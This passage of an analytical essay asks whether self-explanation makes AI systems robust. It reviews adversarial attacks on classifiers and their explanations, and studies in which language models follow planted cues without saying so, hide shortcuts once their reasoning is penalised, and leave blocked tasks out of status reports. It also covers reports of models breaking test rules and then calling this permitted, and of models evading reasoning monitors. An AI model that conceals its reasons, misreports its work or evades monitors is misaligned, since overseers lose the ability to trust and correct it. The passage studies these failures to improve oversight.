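Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, avoided the circularity by never using a robust model. They rewarded gradients that pointed from each picture towards each category, for example from a particular cat towards the average dog. In a better version, they took the directions from a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise.

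On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network classified no pictures correctly under attack. Training with average pictures raised its accuracy to 47% when the attack limited the overall size of the change, and to 11% when it limited each colour value to 8/255. With the diffusion model, accuracy was 55% and 24%. Adversarial training against the matching type of attack reached 61% and 38%. On STL, which has only 5,000 training pictures, the diffusion version reached 44% when the attack limited each colour value, compared with 28% for adversarial training. The method lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures from 94% to 79%.

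This is good evidence that a certain type of interpretability makes image classifiers more robust, but the result depends on the type. If a cat picture's gradient points towards real dogs, the quickest way to get the answer "dog" is to make the cat look like a dog, which takes a large change. Training for such gradients is therefore already close to training for robustness. It also works whether or not anyone looks at the gradients, whereas a message on an operator's screen does not change how the scanner software responds to tape.

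### Work from 2025 and 2026

A concept bottleneck model first scores concepts that people can name and then calculates its answer from those scores. Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2025), in *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?*, tested one that predicts the emotions in film music from seven qualities, such as melodiousness and dissonance. When they attacked it, its errors grew significantly less than those of two black-box models, one of which had the same layers but no training on the seven qualities. It was about as robust as models with adversarial training. Its predictions for unaltered music were slightly worse. Their average correlation with human ratings was 0.67, compared with 0.70 and 0.73 for the black boxes.

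Some or all of the gain could come from extra training data rather than from interpretability. The interpretable model learned the seven qualities from 5,000 clips rated by musicians, while the black boxes trained only on part of a 360-clip collection. Hoedt and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one model on one task.

Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, argues that named concepts give attackers a convenient target. For example, an attacker could suppress the concept "irregular border" so that a skin-cancer model classifies a malignant spot as harmless. In a model that recognised 15 bird species, moving the concept scores a distance of 0.46 was enough to change the answer. Sridhar reports that an extra training penalty raised this distance to over 4,200.

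That figure cannot be the true minimum. The model had 312 concept scores between 0 and 1, so two sets of scores can be at most about 18 apart (the square root of 312). If flipping an answer took a larger change than that, the model would give the same answer for every bird. The distances also measure changes to concept scores rather than to photographs, so they do not show whether a black box would be harder to fool. Sridhar's warning is plausible, but it is weak evidence against the music result.

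Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and altered it until a network assigned it with high confidence to a category such as "cat". For an ordinary network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible dimensions, compared with about ten for real photographs. Almost any picture is therefore close to one that the network classifies as a cat. Across 18 networks, the images varied in fewer dimensions for the more robust networks, but still in about 250 for the best one.

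Most of the images still looked like noise to people. A network that withstood attacks on 43% of test pictures produced nothing recognisable, while one that withstood 71% produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer. A network can therefore become considerably more robust without perceiving images the way people do. Salvatore and colleagues think full robustness will require a closer match to human perception, but their evidence is a correlation and a simplified geometric model.

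Other recent methods leave the effect of interpretability unclear. *Explainability-Guided Defense* (2026) uses explanations to find and suppress misleading features, but combines this with adversarial training. *DeepDefense* (2025) aligns gradients with the input, but its proof of robustness covers only some directions of change, and an attacker can choose the others.

### What explanations give an attacker

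The company that built a model can also attack its explanations. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a developer can hide what a model uses from LIME and SHAP, two popular explanation methods. Both methods query the model with altered versions of a case, which often look unlike real cases, so a developer can make a biased model behave differently on them. *SHLIME* (2025) reproduces the finding that biased classifiers can fool both methods on COMPAS, a set of records on US criminal defendants. An auditor who relied on either method could approve a model that discriminates. Comparing the model's decisions on real cases that differ mainly in the sensitive feature would be a useful second check.

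An attacker can also exploit unstable explanations, for example by changing the stated cause of a correct stop from "cable tray" to "reflection" so that the operator overrides the stop. Ghorbani and co-authors trace much of this instability to the network itself and suggest that limiting how abruptly the network responds to changes in its input may help. If so, making a model more robust could make its explanations more reliable, which is the reverse of the usual argument.

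Explanations can also help someone copy a model. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli et al., 2018) points out that the gradient of a linear model is its list of weights, so a single gradient explanation can reveal nearly everything about the model. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 studies, reports another result from that paper, in which a copy of a digit-recognising network needed ten gradient explanations to reach 95% accuracy, compared with 1,000 ordinary answers. This matters for robustness because an attacker can use the copy to develop adversarial examples, and those that fool one model often fool others.

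Other leaks mainly harm privacy. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, found that gradient-based explanations can reveal whether a particular record was in the training data. The risk varies widely. In one study that Oksuz and colleagues describe, an attack on credit data correctly identified 5% of training records while wrongly flagging 1% of the others, but several attacks on other data did little better than guessing. An explanation can also harm the privacy of the person whose case it explains, even if their record was never in the training data.

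In *DeepLeak*, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) tested 15 explanation methods on image classifiers. Adding noise, cutting off extreme values and hiding parts of the explanation reduced leaks about training data by 46.5% to 95%, while the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average. This suggests that designers can often reduce these leaks without giving up the explanation, at least for the attacks tested.

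### Secrecy and graded access

A common reply to these worries is that secrecy is a poor defence. Security engineers usually assume that attackers will learn how a system works, and try to make it secure anyway. Noack and colleagues note that attacks can be effective without access to a model's gradients. Oksuz and colleagues add that attackers can construct their own explanations from a model's answers, so withholding the official ones does not stop information from leaking.

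Defences that rely on the attacker not adapting have also done badly. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, studied attempts to reconstruct faces from image models. Against one defended model, the standard attack produced an identifiable face 10.5% of the time, but simple changes to the attack raised this to 69.2%. They also found that models that better resist adversarial examples tend to leak more recognisable faces. Features that people recognise may therefore reduce privacy even if nobody releases an explanation.

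*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues for publishing weaknesses in interpretation methods. An attacker could use this knowledge to make an interpretation misleading, but practitioners need it to determine when they can trust an interpretation.

Withholding explanations can still slow an attack. If a service allows 100 requests a day, an attacker who needs 1,000 answers has to continue for ten days, whereas one who needs ten explanations can finish in minutes. The service has more chance to notice the longer attack, unless the attacker spreads the requests over many accounts.

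A compromise is to vary the amount of detail by audience, which the IEEE standard already allows by setting separate levels for each group. The inspection robot's operator could see the stated reason and the camera picture, while only developers could retrieve gradients. Hiding the operator's message would gain little, because an attacker who puts down tape can watch whether the robot stops. A bank that explains loan decisions to anyone who applies has more reason for caution, since the applicant may be the attacker. Oksuz and colleagues also recommend treating stored explanations as sensitive data, with limits on who can read them and how long the company keeps them. These measures offer less protection against an insider.

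### Whether attack belongs under the general claim

Research on resistance to adversarial examples gives little support to the claim that systems become more robust by explaining themselves. In the best experiments, robustness came from constraining the model's gradients, which a developer could do without showing anyone an explanation. Most of this evidence also comes from image classifiers. Oksuz and colleagues found little mature research on privacy attacks that exploit language models' explanations, so the risks for software agents are less clear.

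Recovery from an attack fits the claim better. An operator who can compare the stated reason with the camera picture can override a stop caused by tape, just as they can override one caused by a puddle. But an attacker can choose the tape's appearance to mislead the operator, so a recovery rate from accidental faults may be far too optimistic for attacks. To estimate the rate for attacks, a designer would need testers who can see the explanations and try to make them misleading.

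## When the explanation does not match what the system did

An explanation can mislead an operator even when no one has attacked the system. Suppose the inspection robot's scanner has failed, but the robot reports that a fallen cable tray blocks the passage. The operator sends a worker into a radiation area to clear a passage that is not blocked, and the robot still cannot detect obstacles when it sets off again. A message saying only "stopped" might have done less harm, because the operator would probably have looked at the camera picture before choosing a repair.

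Most of the other benefits of explanation depend on faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the behaviour. A developer who believes a false explanation may change the wrong training data, and an operator may delegate the wrong tasks. If the robot's explanations say that its good decisions come from comparing the scanner with the camera, but it uses only the scanner, its operator will trust it on wet floors, where the comparison would have mattered.

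The simple model of recovery gives a rough idea of how faithful explanations have to be. Without an explanation, operators in the earlier example find the cause of half the failures they notice. If they always believe explanations, the explanations have to be right more than half the time to be worth having. If acting on a false explanation adds 50 units of damage to the 100 that an unrepaired failure causes, the threshold rises to 68%. This assumes that operators without an explanation do no further damage when they cannot find the cause. Operators who can spot some of the false explanations could benefit from a less accurate source of explanations.

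### Wrong, incomplete or written to please

A wrong explanation names something, like the cable tray, that had no effect on what the system did. This can easily happen when a separate program produces the explanation afterwards, for example by guessing from the camera picture why a robot might have stopped.

An incomplete explanation leaves out something that would have changed what the reader did. When a robot stops for an obstacle and reports "Scanner registers an object", the report may be true, but the operator also needs to know that the camera found nothing. Checking each statement does not reveal the omission, because every statement is correct. Designers can prevent some omissions by requiring certain details, such as the camera's reading whenever the robot stops for an obstacle.

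The remaining fault arises when a system learns from ratings of its explanations. If the raters prefer reports of finished work, training favours such reports whether or not the work is finished. A faulty program might misreport successes and failures about equally often, but a system trained this way is most likely to misreport or leave out what the reader would dislike.

In an invented example, an agent fails at 50 of 1,000 tasks, and 30 of its 1,000 reports give the wrong outcome. If the wrong reports are spread evenly across all tasks, one or two failures appear as successes, but if they are all about failed tasks, 30 do. The reports are 97% accurate in both cases, so a designer should measure their accuracy on failed tasks separately.

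### Testing by changing the supposed cause

People cannot judge faithfulness by how convincing an explanation sounds. The more reliable test is to change the supposed cause and see whether the behaviour and the explanation both change. An engineer could replay the inspection robot's recorded sensor data with the object deleted from the scanner readings:

| Behaviour after the change | Explanation after the change | Likely meaning |
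|---|---|---|
| The robot drives on | No longer mentions an object | The explanation was faithful about this cause |
| The robot drives on | Still mentions an object | The explanation does not depend on what caused the stop |
| The robot still stops | No longer mentions an object | The explanation follows the scanner data, but the decision may not |
| The robot still stops | Still mentions an object | The scanner reading probably caused neither |

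The third result is the hardest to interpret. The robot may have had two sufficient reasons to stop, such as an object and a low battery. In that case, it would still stop after the object was deleted, even though the original explanation was partly right. The engineer would have to remove each cause separately and then both together.

The same method can find omissions if the engineer changes something that the explanation does not mention. If the explanation mentioned only an object, but the robot drives on after someone recharges its battery, the explanation left out a cause. However, engineers can test only for omissions they think of. Edited data can also be so unlike anything the robot encounters in use that the robot's reaction reveals little about normal operation. When a system behaves partly at random, as language models usually do, a single comparison proves almost nothing. Karvonen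 and colleagues, for example, ran each version of their code snippet 30 times.

The test with randomised layers, which Adebayo and colleagues also used in their debugging experiments, changes the model instead of the input. It comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), in which Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues randomised image classifiers layer by layer, starting nearest the output, and compared the heatmaps before and after. Randomising a network destroys what it learned, so a heatmap of what the network uses should change considerably. Heatmaps made from plain gradients did, but those from guided backpropagation stayed similar even after the researchers had randomised the upper layers. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, which left nothing meaningful to learn, and some methods again gave heatmaps much like those for a properly trained network.

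The researchers compared the failing methods to an edge detector, a program that outlines the shapes in a picture without using a classifier. The comparison helps explain why such heatmaps convinced people. The outline of a bird looks like a sensible reason for the answer "bird", whatever the network used.

This test can only rule methods out, because a heatmap might change completely when the network changes and still highlight the wrong pixels. The result is also from 2018 and concerns image classifiers, while today's software agents mostly explain their actions in words.

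### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Agents also send their users status reports on what they have done. Both serve as explanations, but a model generates each word from the words before it, so its chain of thought can help produce the action, whereas a status report is written after the work it describes. The chain of thought is therefore more likely to be faithful, though the model can still do part of the work without writing it down.

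*Beyond the Black Box*, by Siegel and Turpin, describes an experiment in which models' explanations did not reflect why they gave their answers. Researchers at the AI company Scale trained models on questions with a planted cue, such as "A Stanford professor believes the answer is A". The training rewarded the answer that the cue pointed to, even if it was incorrect. The models learned to give that answer, then wrote reasoning that argued for A on its merits and did not mention the professor. Someone who read only the reasoning would look for a mistake in the argument, when the sentence about the professor had caused the answer. A developer could confirm this by deleting that sentence and checking whether the answer changed.

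The researchers then trained models to report when a cue had influenced their answers, before training them with the same flawed rewards. These models still learned to follow the cues, but they almost always reported doing so, including for kinds of cue that were not in the earlier training. Standard models left this out in the vast majority of cases. The reports did not improve the answers, and they help only if someone reads them and corrects the reward. A model trained this way might also report using a cue that had no effect, so a developer would still want to remove the cue and compare the answers.

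Training can accidentally make a model's explanations match its behavior less well. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

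The 61% fall in mentioned shortcuts would be misleading on its own, as an example with invented totals shows. Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts before the penalty and mentioned 888 of them. After a 61% fall, it mentions 346. If those are 63.6% of all the shortcuts it now takes, the total is about 545. A developer who counted shortcuts by reading the reasoning would therefore overestimate the improvement and miss 198 shortcuts, up from 112 before the penalty.

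This probably happens because a penalty on the text reinforces any change that makes the text look better, and leaving out a sentence is often easier than solving the task properly. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Both experiments' results make sense if training tends to produce whatever text it rewards, in which case a developer who penalises admissions should expect fewer of them.

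Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose a reward that avoids judging the content. It favours reasoning that carries information about the model's own output. In simplified form, the amount of information is

I(R; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | R)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output Y before anyone reads the reasoning R, and H(Y | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If an agent is equally likely to delete a file or keep it, the uncertainty is one bit. Reasoning that always shows which of the two will happen carries one bit, while "now dealing with the file" carries none.

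They tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less useful to a reader in different ways, for example because training had compressed it or taught the model to get past a checking program. The reasoning improved in all three. On models without such damage, the reward also made unsafe responses easier to predict from the reasoning.

However, an agent's reasoning can predict an action perfectly and still give a false reason for it. "I will delete this file because it is a duplicate" fully predicts the deletion even if the agent deletes the file to free up space. The method should therefore help a supervisor stop a bad action in time, but it offers less to a developer who has to find out why the agent chose it.

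### Status reports

Users who delegate a long task may skip the system's reasoning and read only the few lines at the end, so an omission there can hide a failure. Suppose an agent has to average a month of radiation readings, but one day's file is missing. If it averages the other days and reports the result without mentioning the gap, the number will look plausible and the user will have no reason to check it.

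AI companies test for this by creating the obstacle themselves, so they know what an accurate report would contain. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists tests of whether models conceal or misrepresent obstacles that keep them from completing a task, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes one called "Blocker Deception".

According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both new models scored about the same as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A model's behavior can therefore improve even as it becomes less likely to report problems, and a user who relied on its reports would miss some of the remaining failures.

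OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce these omissions. This is encouraging because adding instructions takes much less work than new training. The reduction also suggests that the models can often report the obstacle but do not do so by default. A company that builds its own agent on the same model would have to write similar instructions and test whether they work in that agent.

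Such tests may not give the right rate for ordinary use, because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. In one study, OpenAI found that models which reasoned a lot about what an evaluation required unexpectedly respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use. If the same is true of status reports, the tests are better for comparing how much models omit than for estimating how often any one model does so.

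Asking the agent directly is a weak substitute for a good report. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* covers tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic had to find hidden strings of text in simulated computer systems without breaking certain rules. They broke or tried to get around the rules in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. The true rates may be higher because the software that checked the runs could have missed some cases.

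When the researchers asked afterwards about prohibited actions, the models described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time. Even when they acknowledged what they had done, they often presented it as permitted. AISI cautions that such cheating is not necessarily meant to deceive, and that a model may have misread the rules. This suggests that it is more useful for users to ask factual questions such as "Which computers did you connect to?", because they can compare the answer with a log. The answer to "Did you follow the rules?" also depends on how the agent interprets the rules.

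### The trend in visible reasoning

Written reasoning is most informative when a model cannot do the task without it. Someone who needs paper to multiply two long numbers leaves a record of the method, but someone who can do it mentally may write only the answer, or add working afterwards for show.

Models are getting better at solving mathematics problems without written working. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes tests in which AISI measured the difficulty of the problems models could solve this way by the time a strong competition student would need. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best earlier model tested. Both times are estimates, but the difference is large. A supervisor would want an explanation for a decision that would take an expert half an hour, and a model may now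 be able to make such a decision without leaving any visible steps.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied what affects the usefulness of a model's written reasoning for oversight. They measured this indirectly, by testing how well a model reasons without writing and how well it can alter its written reasoning when told to. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training were also better at reasoning without writing, and some changes to the network's design also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and training on text from other models could make written reasoning easier to alter. Since developers use most of these methods to make models more capable, the researchers expect written reasoning to become less useful for oversight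 as models improve.

The second measure has already risen sharply. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* describes an earlier study in which 13 models altered their reasoning as instructed, for example by avoiding a certain word, in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that GPT-6 Astra did so in 60.9% of cases when the reasoning was about 750 to 1,250 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Two earlier models managed it far less often, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% of cases and GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%.

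Neither measure shows how often explanations are unfaithful in practice. A model that could solve a problem without writing may still write out the steps it uses, and one that can avoid a word on request may never do so otherwise. AISI also explicitly instructed models to omit content in its tests, and they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. But some recent models are better at evading monitors that read their reasoning, although Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that this model does worse on hard tasks when it tries to evade them.

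Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report on AISI's tests, that many of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. Designers who rely on visible reasoning should therefore repeat the faithfulness tests with every new model.

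### When an imperfect explanation still helps

One reply is that an explanation does not have to be perfect to be useful. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, accept that reading a model's reasoning misses some misbehaviour, but they recommend it alongside other safety methods because every known way of overseeing AI has gaps. In the recovery example, too, explanations that were right 80% of the time would reduce losses even if the false ones caused extra damage.

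The reply is strong when users know where the errors occur. Suppose the inspection robot's explanations are right 90% of the time on dry floors and 40% on wet ones, and four failures in five happen on dry floors. The average is 80%, well above the 68% threshold. An operator who knew only the average would follow the explanations everywhere, even on wet floors, where they do more harm than good. If the operator knew both figures, they would follow the explanations on dry floors and look at the camera picture on wet ones.

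It also holds when someone can easily check the explanation. If a coding agent reports that all tests pass, the user can run the tests again, so it hardly matters whether the report is faithful. A wrong explanation may even save time by pointing to the right part of the system, as Walker's participants found with faulty suggestions about a robot arm. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) likewise defines monitorability by everything an observer can examine, including a system's actions and outputs.

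A check works only if the evidence is independent of the agent and bears on the claim. A log that the agent writes itself is only another status report, and an agent that can edit the tests can make them pass. Even an independent log has limits. It can show that a purchasing agent opened three of the five offers it claims to have compared, but not whether it chose the winner on price or because of an advertisement on the page. Finding out means rerunning the comparison without the advertisement, which is easy with a software agent in a test environment but often impossible with a robot that has already dropped an object.

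The reply is weakest where the explanation is the only sign of a problem. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitors can miss a problem when little besides the written reasoning points to it. The purchasing agent's order may look ordinary, so a reviewer who reads a sensible justification has no reason to investigate further.

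Checking each line of a status report can expose false statements but not omissions. To find omissions, a user can go through the log and check whether the report mentions each error and skipped step. This would catch the missing radiation file if the agent had tried to open it. If the agent never tried, the log would contain no error, and the user would need a list of the files that should have been there.
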